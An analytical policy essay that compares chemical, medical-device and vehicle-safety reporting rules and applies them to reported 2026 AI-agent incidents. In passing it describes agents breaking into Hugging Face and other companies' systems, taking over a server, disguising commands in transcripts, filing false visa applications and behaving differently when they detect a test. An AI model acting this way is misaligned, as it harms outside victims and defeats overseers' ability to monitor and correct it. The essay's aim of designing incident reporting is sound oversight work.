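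Proving the risk of one substance at a time is slow. In 1989 OSHA lowered its limits for 212 substances and added limits for 164 more. It expected these changes to prevent 683 deaths a year. Opponents challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428 because OSHA had not quantified the risk from each substance or justified its safety factors. In 2014 OSHA had limits for about 470 substances, most of them unchanged since 1971, while companies were making or importing more than 7,600 chemicals in bulk. An AI authority that had to prove the risk of each model separately would probably fall behind even faster.

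### Data before sale

A legislature can spare the authority some of this work by making companies produce the evidence. The EU did this in 2006 with *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, known as REACH. Where the regulation requires registration, Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making a substance in the EU or selling it there until they have registered it with the required data. Medicines law also requires evidence before sale. Under the American workplace rule, by contrast, the old limit stays in place when there are no data.

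Cyprus's Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance says REACH places the burden of proof on companies, which must show that their chemicals pose no hazard. Article 5 by itself only requires companies to register a substance before selling it. This shifts the burden of producing data to them, but the article does not require them to convince anyone that the substance is safe.

The data also have to be good, and someone has to check them. ClientEarth's campaign paper *No data, no market made real* objects that the EU's chemicals agency withholds the names of companies that break their registration duties. ClientEarth's *Give bite to REACH* cites a 2023 inspection report in which 40% of inspected companies had breached REACH's separate duties on authorisation. Inspectors may have picked companies they already suspected, so the share among all companies could be lower.

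A similar rule for AI would require developers to submit test results before release. It might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research prototype. REACH exempts product and process research from registration, as reachonline.eu's *No data, no market* lists beside Article 5. An AI law with the same exemption could fail to cover the riskiest period of testing.

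### Reports of substantial risk

Under section 8(e) of the U.S. Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk. The company must report even if it does not believe the conclusion and nobody has proved it. However, a company that never tests its product may never have anything to report. Section 8(e) is better than REACH at getting companies to share the data they have, but worse at getting them to create data.

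DuPont kept such information about PFOA to itself. It had used the chemical to make Teflon products since 1951. According to EPA's (2013) memorandum on the settlement, DuPont studied pregnant workers at its West Virginia plant and had evidence by 1981 that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. By 1987 it also knew that tap water near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline. EPA learned of both in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont. In 2004 Bilott sent EPA blood tests from 12 local people, which showed 15.7 to 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with a national average of about 5.

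EPA alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted and were "not conclusive of substantial risk". Section 8(e) does not require conclusive data, but the argument still mattered for the penalty. EPA's policy reserved the full daily fine for failures that directly disrupted its work on a risk, and EPA would have had to prove the disruption. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year time limit applied. EPA calculated what each argument could do to the fine for withholding the 1981 data:

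| Outcome in court | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Full daily fine from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183.8 million |
| Full daily fine, but only for the last five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| Whole period, but no direct disruption proved | $6.1 million |

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million for all eight alleged violations and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that DuPont admitted no liability. The penalty was under 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data alone, so daily fines are a weaker threat than they look if a company can dispute what the missing report would have changed.

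A duty worded like section 8(e) would probably have applied to OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Taken together, the warnings its staff had by 5 July 2026 reasonably support the conclusion that the agents posed a substantial risk to other people's systems. OpenAI could reply that no one person had put the warnings together, which again raises the question of whose knowledge counts. An authority would also need a way to find out when a company fails to report a risk. Bilott's lawsuit exposed such a failure for PFOA, and outside researchers exposed one for the German wiki.

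### Test results instead of exposure data

An agency that had to prove a significant risk from an AI model would have no dose-response curve, and nobody has agreed on what the dose would be. It could be the number of runs, the hours of operation or an agent's access to networks and passwords. The agency would also have to decide which harms count, because OSHA's figure of one in 1,000 refers to deaths and the agents in July took credentials and code.

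Chemical regulators often turn to animal tests when human data are missing. Stevens mentioned one in which 100 of 200 animals died during 11 months of breathing vinyl chloride at 50 ppm, and said OSHA could base a finding of significant risk on such results. OSHA's 1996 rule, *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene*, relied on "animal and human data". The plurality's reasoning would not rule out tests of AI models as the same kind of evidence. Model tests have an advantage over animal tests, because testers can examine the product itself instead of another species and can repeat a scenario thousands of times.

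The results are hard to apply to ordinary use. Toxicologists give animals high doses and estimate the effect of low ones. Tests with safeguards switched off are similar, and OpenAI's later experiment suggests that they can greatly overstate how often a model attacks in ordinary use. But a model can also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem with no real counterpart in toxicology, so a bad result is stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety.

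The burden of proof determines how much a good test result helps a developer. If a model fails in one run out of 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A developer that had to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 could do so with about 3,000 clean runs, provided that they resembled real use. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need about three million. If nobody runs any tests, the side with the burden of proof loses, whether that is the developer or the authority.

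In a hypothetical example, an authority with the burden of proof finds that agents break into outside systems in one of every 20,000 test runs, and that ordinary safeguards reduce the rate a hundredfold, to one in two million. At ten million runs a day, it would estimate five break-ins a day. The plurality would probably have accepted this sort of estimate if experts supported the assumptions. The authority would still have to explain why five break-ins a day are a significant risk, and a developer would dispute the hundredfold reduction, which may not hold for its own model.

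Test results can probably justify monitoring well before they can justify a ban. According to a Justice Department brief, when OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lowering dust limits in cottonseed mills, medical experts still unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to gather the missing evidence. An authority could likewise require AI developers to search their logs for break-ins. The evidence would have to accumulate quickly, though, because a developer may replace a model before anyone finishes studying it. Benzene was the same substance in 1987 as in 1978, so later studies could settle the earlier dispute.

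## Medicines, medical devices and reporting on suspicion

OSHA had to prove that benzene was dangerous before it could lower the limit. For a new medicine, U.S. law puts the initial burden of proof on the company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug only if its maker shows that it is safe for its intended use and provides substantial evidence, from controlled trials, that it works. Makers of the riskiest medical devices face a similar test. Makers of many other devices need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

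Trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one in 10,000 patients, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) of producing no cases. Companies therefore have a second duty after approval, to report suspected harm. Doubt about safety keeps a product off the market before approval, but afterwards it only obliges the company to report, and the product normally stays on sale while someone investigates.

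### What a device maker must report

The American rule for devices is Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its central provision, in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires a report when the company learns, from any source, of information that "reasonably suggests" that a device it sells:

- may have played a part in killing or seriously injuring someone; or
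- has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to help cause such harm if it happened again, in this device or a similar device.

FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), which is nonbinding guidance, explains these phrases. Facts, observations and professional opinions can "reasonably suggest" an event if they would lead the company to reasonably conclude that the device caused or may have caused the harm. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. The device may be one of several factors. FDA includes indirect harm from a failed diagnostic device, injuries from user error, and complications that the product's label warns about.

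A device maker must report a single injury that its product *may* have caused, even if it believes the product is safe overall. This threshold is lower than the "substantial risk" test for chemicals in section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act.

The second clause applies even if nobody was hurt. FDA presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again, so the company only has to judge what a recurrence would do. FDA considers death or serious injury "likely" if the chance that a recurrence would cause it is "not remote". Suppose an infusion pump runs too fast and a nurse stops it in time. The company must report this near miss if the same fault could seriously injure the next patient. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again. This presumption lasts until two years pass without another such case, or until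 the company shows with valid data that the likelihood is remote.

None of the AI incidents of 2026 is known to have caused a death or serious injury, so a similar rule for AI would need to list different harms, such as unauthorised action on other people's systems. The presumption of recurrence would have suited the visa applications, since Anthropic's agents filed 19 more of them three months after the first.

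Part 803 covers devices that a company markets, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The words "similar device" partly close this gap. In FDA's example, a foreign manufacturer's device malfunctions abroad and has no U.S. approval. The manufacturer should still report the malfunction if it sells a similar device in the United States that would be likely to cause serious harm in the same way. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that its prototype's behaviour was irrelevant to its products, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part in the attack.

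### Deadlines and awareness

The company normally has 30 calendar days to report. It has five working days if the event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

The 30-day period starts when *any* employee becomes aware of the information. For events that need urgent remedial action, the five-day period starts when the information reaches someone who supervises technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or whose job includes handling such reports. FDA does not expect non-technical staff to recognise an urgent danger.

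These definitions would have mattered for OpenAI, where different people knew of different warnings. If the forbidden internet access that one team saw in late May had counted as a reportable malfunction, the 30-day deadline would have fallen in late June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A deadline of five working days from the discovery of the server takeover on 5 July would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the agents began breaking in. But the FDA does not treat the repair of a single device as remedial action, and OpenAI could have argued that it had only rebuilt a single server.

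The company does not need to know the cause when it files. It must investigate each event, evaluate the cause, explain any gaps in its report and send new information within 30 days of receiving it. FDA expects the report to include anything the company could learn by asking the hospital or testing the device. If the hospital will not return the device, the company must still analyse the event, for example by looking at similar cases and manufacturing records. Section 8(e) does not impose a duty to create evidence in this way.

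### Decisions not to report

A manufacturer need not report if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. It must keep that information on file for at least two years, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it. A company that does not report therefore has the burden of producing evidence to support that decision.

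The manufacturer still makes the first judgement. In an FDA example, a surgeon believes a device worked properly and a colleague believes it failed. The manufacturer has to investigate and weigh both opinions, but it need not report a malfunction if it concludes there was none.

A report is "not necessarily an admission" that the device caused the event, and the company may deny that the report is an admission, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has a similar protection for safety reports on medicines, foods and cosmetics, according to an archived copy from FDA. A company can therefore report an ambiguous case without conceding a later lawsuit. The protection is narrow, since FDA can still act on the facts in the report. A company that fails to report risks seizure of its products, a court order, fines or criminal prosecution.

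### How assessors grade a suspicion

The reports do not establish whether the product caused the harm. For medicines, assessors often grade the link afterwards with the Naranjo scale, a questionnaire that gives a score based on ten questions. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) introduced the scale and had two physicians and four pharmacists classify 63 published cases as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. When the raters relied on definitions of these categories, any two of them agreed on only 41% to 57% of the cases. When they used the scale, they agreed on 83% to 92%.

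In this invented case, a man takes a new antibiotic for a sore throat and develops a rash three days later. His doctor examines the rash and stops the drug, and the rash fades within four days. A blood test then shows that he had a virus that can also cause a rash. The points follow the instructions for the scale in LiverTox, a U.S. government reference on drugs and liver injury.

| Question | Answer in this case | Points |
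|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | No, only one published report | 0 |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | Yes | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | Yes | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | Nobody tried | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | Yes, the virus | −1 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | Nobody tried | 0 |
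| 7. Was there a toxic level of the drug in the blood? | Nobody measured it | 0 |
| 8. Did the severity change with the dose? | The dose stayed the same | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | No | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | Yes, the doctor saw the rash | +1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

A score of 9 or more means a reaction is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. The rash is therefore a possible reaction to the antibiotic. If tests had ruled out the virus and every other explanation, question 5 would have scored +2 and the total would have been 6, which is probable. If the rash had also returned with a second course of the drug, the total would have been 8, which is still probable.

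The answer to question 5 alone can change a case's score by three points, and Naranjo and colleagues found that raters disagreed on that question most. A yes to question 3 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a viral rash would have faded anyway.

The WHO-UMC system uses six categories instead of a score. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden developed it with national centres in the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme.

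| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to withdrawal; no other explanation; a specific, recognised medical event; confirmed by re-exposure if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to withdrawal; other causes unlikely; re-exposure not required |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible explanations |
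| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining them |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can complete or verify |

The invented case is "possible" here too, and would become "probable" without the virus. It could probably never become "certain", even if the rash returned with a second course, because an ordinary rash is not specific enough to a drug. On the Naranjo scale, that return plus one more published report would bring the total to 9, or "definite", so two respected methods can give different answers on the same facts.

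When a case is rated "possible", another explanation may be equally likely. A claimant who had to prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence would then lose, unless the law presumed causation, as some vaccine injury compensation programs do. The same facts can still be enough for a report. Most case reports are rated "possible" or "probable", so a reporting rule that required certainty would produce very few reports.

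Agreement between raters does not show that they are right. Naranjo and colleagues had no independent way to establish which cases were true drug reactions, so they compared the raters with a consensus of three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper. The scale also works poorly for some kinds of harm. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the scale agreed on 45% of cases, compared with 72% for a scale designed for the liver.

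Regulators seldom rely on one case. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety signal (a possible new risk that deserves investigation) typically takes more than one report. For a series of cases, UMC uses the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965, including consistency between studies and whether more exposure produces more harm.

### Under-reporting

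A low threshold does not guarantee that people report. Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), combined 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies looked intensively for drug reactions and estimated how many had reached an official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In general practice, the median was 80% for more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious reactions.

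Each report represents about 17 reactions if 94% of reactions go unreported, about six if 82% do, and 50 if 98% do. If the number of reports doubles, a regulator therefore cannot tell whether a drug is doing twice as much harm or doctors are now reporting 12% of reactions instead of 6%.

The median dates from 20 years ago, but *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still describes under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems. A 2009 version of the review strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Neither review measures how often manufacturers break their legal duty to report, but manufacturers cannot report reactions that nobody has told them about.

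AI developers depend less on such reports when they hold records of what their models did. Anthropic, for example, found three break-ins in its own test records. Developers lose this advantage when a customer runs a model on its own machines and keeps the logs.

### Reports on AI-enabled devices

The FDA already receives reports on AI-enabled medical devices. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026), in *FDA AI Search*, count more than 1,200 such devices with FDA authorisation, many of which help doctors read scans. Reports on them go into MAUDE, the same public database that holds reports on pacemakers and catheters.

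A review of AI safety in healthcare, *From model failure to system harm*, describes an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses, so at least 71% described none of the three. In a separate 2026 study, 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled.

Neither figure shows how often AI devices harm patients, because MAUDE does not record how often doctors use them. More reports do not solve this problem. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) drew on 8,617 reports about catheters that remove blood clots, and still could not calculate the probability of a complication. It gives only relative rates and warns that some manufacturers are more inclined to report than others.

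AI failures are also hard to find in the reports. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes the reports as containing names, dates, a type of event (malfunction, injury or death) and a free-text account. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers had to search by device and manufacturer name. They then sorted the problems into 27 broad categories, one of which covers both ordinary software and AI, so it could include both a frozen screen and a wrong prediction.

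Some failures may never be reported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures the problems of AI, and notes that many critics worry about unrepresentative training data. Suppose a program misses 8% of tumours in one group of patients and 4% in another. Each missed tumour, if noticed at all, looks like an ordinary error, and the difference between the groups appears only when someone compares many results. An investigator also has to know which software version made the error, because devices can be updated. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

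*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes extending this type of reporting to AI in general. At first, only narrowly defined, severe events would have to be reported, and reports of lesser harms would be voluntary, because broad or vague duties could discourage participation or flood the system with poor data. That risk is real, but doctors rarely volunteer reports about medicines, and if developers did so as rarely, a regulator would hear of few near misses. The malfunction clause for medical devices is a better model for near misses, since it requires reports of harmless failures only if a recurrence could do serious damage.

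### Re-exposure for AI models

Some of Naranjo's questions are much easier to answer for an AI model than for a patient. Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspected drug again just to see whether it does harm, but an investigator with access to a model can often repeat an incident in a sealed copy of the original environment, much as the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July test.

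Replays are most useful for question 4, on re-exposure. An investigator can run the same scenario 1,000 times and obtain a rate instead of a single yes or no. Suppose the model attacks an outside system in 30 runs, and an older model in the same scenario attacks in two. The older model serves as the placebo in question 6, and the comparison suggests that something about the newer model contributes to the attacks. If the replays produce no attacks, the result is harder to interpret because the model may have detected the test. Naranjo's scale subtracts a point if the reaction does not return, but if the model's output shows that it recognised the replay, "do not know", which scores zero, would be the fairer answer.

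Investigators can also use replays to answer the question about withdrawal. During the real attack on Hugging Face, many agents stopped at about the same time for unknown reasons, and the company cut off access the next day, so the end of the attack revealed little about its cause. In a replay, investigators can remove one suspected factor at a time, such as an instruction or the shared message board, and see whether the attacks stop. They could also test a version of the dose question by varying the number of agents or the length of a run.

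Investigators can establish timing without a replay, but they need accurate logs. OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their commands in the transcripts, so investigators should compare the developer's records with the victim's.

Alternative causes remain hard to rule out. The Naranjo instructions exclude mere risk factors, so the internet connection left open in Anthropic's tests is not an alternative cause, because it could not have broken into a company by itself. Interactions between agents are harder to assess. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody could test all 244,650 possible pairs. Records from outside the model are also needed to establish whether a different intruder used the same exposed password, or whether a victim's later losses came from the break-in, because a replay cannot show either.

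Question 1, on earlier reports, is useful only if other developers disclose their incidents. Question 7, on toxic levels in the blood, has no obvious counterpart for AI.

This assumes the developer has kept the model, its instructions, its software tools and a copy of the environment. A device maker cannot close its file just because a hospital has kept the device. Similarly, an AI developer should not be able to delete a prototype and then answer "do not know" to the question about re-exposure. A reporting law could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep the model until the investigation ends.

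## Car defects and crash reports that need no proven cause

A medical device maker must report an injury that its product may have caused, so it has to consider the cause. American car safety law requires no finding about cause in two situations. The regulator can establish that a car has a defect by counting failures, without explaining them. Since 2021, companies have also had to report certain crashes involving automated driving, even if nobody suspects the software.

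### The Wheels case

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to notify owners of safety-related defects, and since 1974 manufacturers have also had to repair those defects free of charge. If a manufacturer refuses an order to notify owners, the government has to sue. The court then decides for itself whether there is a defect, which the government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence.

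The leading case is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit that lawyers call *Wheels*. General Motors (GM) had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with 810,000 three-piece wheels, and some of the wheels broke suddenly. In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident to the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 1970 the agency ordered GM to notify the owners. GM refused, arguing that owners had broken the wheels by overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers.

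The government presented sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. Its statistician estimated that the government would have found 1,503 if it had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure. These figures are about 0.05% and 0.19% of the wheels. The government argued that the cause of the failures was irrelevant, and the trial judge agreed, so it made little effort to find out how heavily the owners had loaded their trucks. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks that had stayed within the limits in the owner's manual.

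The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes careless treatment that a manufacturer should expect, such as some overloading. A number is "significant" if it is more than minimal, and it will usually be a small share of the parts sold. Courts should consider how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety.

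| Question | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|
| Did a significant number of the parts fail? | The government |
| Did they fail for reasons other than age and wear? | The government, though the failures themselves are enough if the part should last as long as the vehicle |
| Do the failures create an unreasonable risk? | The government |
| Did owners abuse the part in a gross and unforeseeable way? | The manufacturer |
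| Which fault in design or production made the part fail? | Nobody |

Once the government has proved its part of the case, the court presumes that the failures happened in normal operation. Without this presumption, the government would have had to prove that no truck in its evidence had ever been grossly overloaded. The presumption shifts both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion to GM, so GM would lose if the evidence on abuse were evenly balanced.

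GM still won the right to a trial, because some of the government's witnesses had overloaded their trucks. One truck weighed 9,700 pounds with its load, although the correct limit for these trucks was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds. But a plate on every truck gave the maximum as 7,500 pounds, and a 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a motorboat, which weakened GM's defence.

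By then more than six years had passed since Nader's letter, so a favourable presumption does not guarantee a quick result. In 1974 Congress had tried to reduce the harm from such delays by letting the agency order a provisional notice while a case continues. But a notice without a free repair may achieve little. The court cited figures showing that 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused.

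### Unreasonable risk in later cases

In *Wheels*, the court did not have to decide what makes a risk unreasonable, because nobody disputed that a collapsing wheel is dangerous. In a later case, GM disputed that carburettors that could leak fuel and start engine fires posed an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit applied its "commonsense" approach from *Wheels* and ruled against GM, because a sudden engine fire was dangerous enough to make the risk unreasonable and some fires were still likely to happen.

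The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* concerned a steering part in old Cadillacs. GM had won at trial, but the majority held that the government should have won without a trial. Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, agreed that GM's victory could not stand but wanted a retrial. After these rulings, an agency that can show engine fires or lost steering has to prove much less than OSHA did with benzene, since it does not need to estimate how many people the defect will hurt.

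Counting failures is not always enough to show a defect. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the *Wheels* test and its presumption, but GM won. The government argued that the rear wheels of some 1980 models locked too early under braking and made the cars skid. Any car can skid on a wet road, so a count of skids is much weaker evidence of a defect than a count of broken wheels.

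### The Standing General Order

NHTSA can order companies to file reports, and in 2021 it issued an order to collect data on crashes involving automation. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which can steer and control speed together but which a person must supervise constantly.

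A crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended and the crash had one of the listed outcomes. The company therefore has to report such a crash even if the software handed control back to the driver a moment before the impact. An unsuccessful attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. Reporting deadlines depend on the outcome and the type of system.

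| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 calendar days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
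| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A company must report a crash without anyone having to decide whether the software was at fault. If a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi and an airbag inflates, the robotaxi company must report it. The company has five days from when it receives notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and it cannot wait until it has verified the facts. The order also covers prototypes, which the reporting rule for medical devices largely excludes. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

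Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that they had to keep staff available at weekends to meet this deadline, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies. It estimates that each report takes about two hours to prepare, which works out at roughly $250 in labour, and that its staff can review most reports in about 15 minutes. Because each report takes so little time and money, a regulator can accept many false alarms.

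In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged for now and said it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

NHTSA uses crash reports to choose what to investigate, but a report does not establish a defect. If a manufacturer fought a recall in court, NHTSA would still have to meet the *Wheels* test. An investigation can start from very few crashes. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes one that NHTSA opened in September into a driver assistance system after five collisions with stopped vehicles.

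### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by GM. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), then in force, required Cruise to report the accident within one day and file an update within ten, even if the other driver had caused it. Cruise filed both, but according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, neither disclosed the dragging. Cruise disclosed it in another update the following month. It maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith.

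NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched a video it had requested from Cruise. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that the video California's regulators first received ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging.

Newsday reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence and that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept at least two years of closer supervision. SFist (2024) reported a fine of $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission and a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million with the injured woman.

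The trigger worked, since NHTSA learned of the crash promptly. But the most important fact about the software's behaviour was missing from the report, and NHTSA found it only because it asked for the original recording. An AI developer's summary of an agent's logs could likewise stop before the events that reflect badly on the developer.

### Disputes about the data

The order does not require companies to report mileage. If one company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 20 in two million, the first has five times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Marsh, 2026) asked the agency to publish miles per incident. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system, not meant for comparing companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for spotting a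 new fault, but without mileage it is hard to tell whether a rise in crashes comes from worse software or more driving. NHTSA did require Cruise to report mileage as part of the 2024 settlement.

Marsh, who runs the company Robo Shepherd, also objected that the order counts crashes that no software could have prevented, such as when another driver rear-ends a stationary car. He proposed requiring reports only if the system contributed to the event, failed to prevent it or could have reduced the harm. NHTSA kept its definition to limit subjective judgements by companies. The agency has the better argument, because Marsh's test would let a company decide whether its own software was to blame before anyone else saw the evidence. The 2025 amendment had already removed many minor collisions of this type from the reporting requirement.

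Marsh proposed adding near misses to the reporting requirement, but NHTSA rejected this as too burdensome. A rule triggered only by crashes can therefore miss dangerous behaviour, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance without touching it. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles.

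Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, pointed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the data collection to transmit crash information. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on such crashes is probably incomplete.

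This can make a careful company look dangerous. If two companies each have 100 reportable crashes, and one detects 90 while the other detects 30, the first appears to have three times as many crashes. The NTSB recommended that new cars with Level 2 systems automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports proposed that any company able to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to find the crashes. NHTSA answered that notice can come from any source and that the agency itself checks police reports, news stories and complaints. That helps with crashes someone else has noticed, but a company still can't report a crash it never hears about.

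Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA responded that federal law protects confidential business information and that it limits what companies can claim. The agency sees the full text, so the redactions mainly prevent outside researchers from checking its work.

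### An observable trigger for AI agents

For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a crash is probably unauthorised access to a computer system outside the developer's or user's control. A rule based on this would require the developer to report such access whether the cause was the model, the instructions or a badly configured test. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but not every incident of 2026.

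| Event in 2026 | Would the trigger apply? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's servers | Yes |
| Claude enters three companies' systems | Yes |
| Claude submits malicious code to a software project in the UK institute's test | Probably not, if the project accepted code from anyone |
| Anthropic's agents file visa applications | Probably not, because they used a public website |
| OpenAI's agents post on the German wiki | Unclear, because it depends on who was allowed to edit |
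| OpenAI's agents take over a server belonging to OpenAI | No, because the server was internal |

It is harder to observe whether an action was unauthorised than whether an airbag inflated, because authorisation depends on what the system's owner allowed. A law could instead list technical facts, such as an agent using a password that nobody had issued to it or its user, or running code on a stranger's machine. The list could also include false submissions to public bodies, which would cover the visa applications.

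A 30-second window would be far too short, because Claude's malicious package and the keys some of OpenAI's agents left behind stayed usable for much longer. The trigger should therefore apply to whatever an agent leaves in place, even if the agent stopped days earlier.

The trigger would also cover events where the model is hardly to blame. A criminal might direct an agent to break into a bank, or an employee might give one a password that a supplier had cancelled. Excluding such cases would require the developer to judge the cause before reporting, which is what NHTSA tried to avoid. It would be simpler to include them and have the developer report what the user had asked for. But if there were millions of trivial cases, the law would need something like NHTSA's $1,000 threshold.

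Uneven detection would be at least as serious a problem for AI as it is for cars. Anthropic learned of its three break-ins only in its July review, so a five-day deadline would not have started until then. The duty Consumer Reports proposed for carmakers would suit AI developers that keep records of their agents' runs. These developers could also report how many runs had internet access, which would give the authority the denominator that NHTSA lacks.

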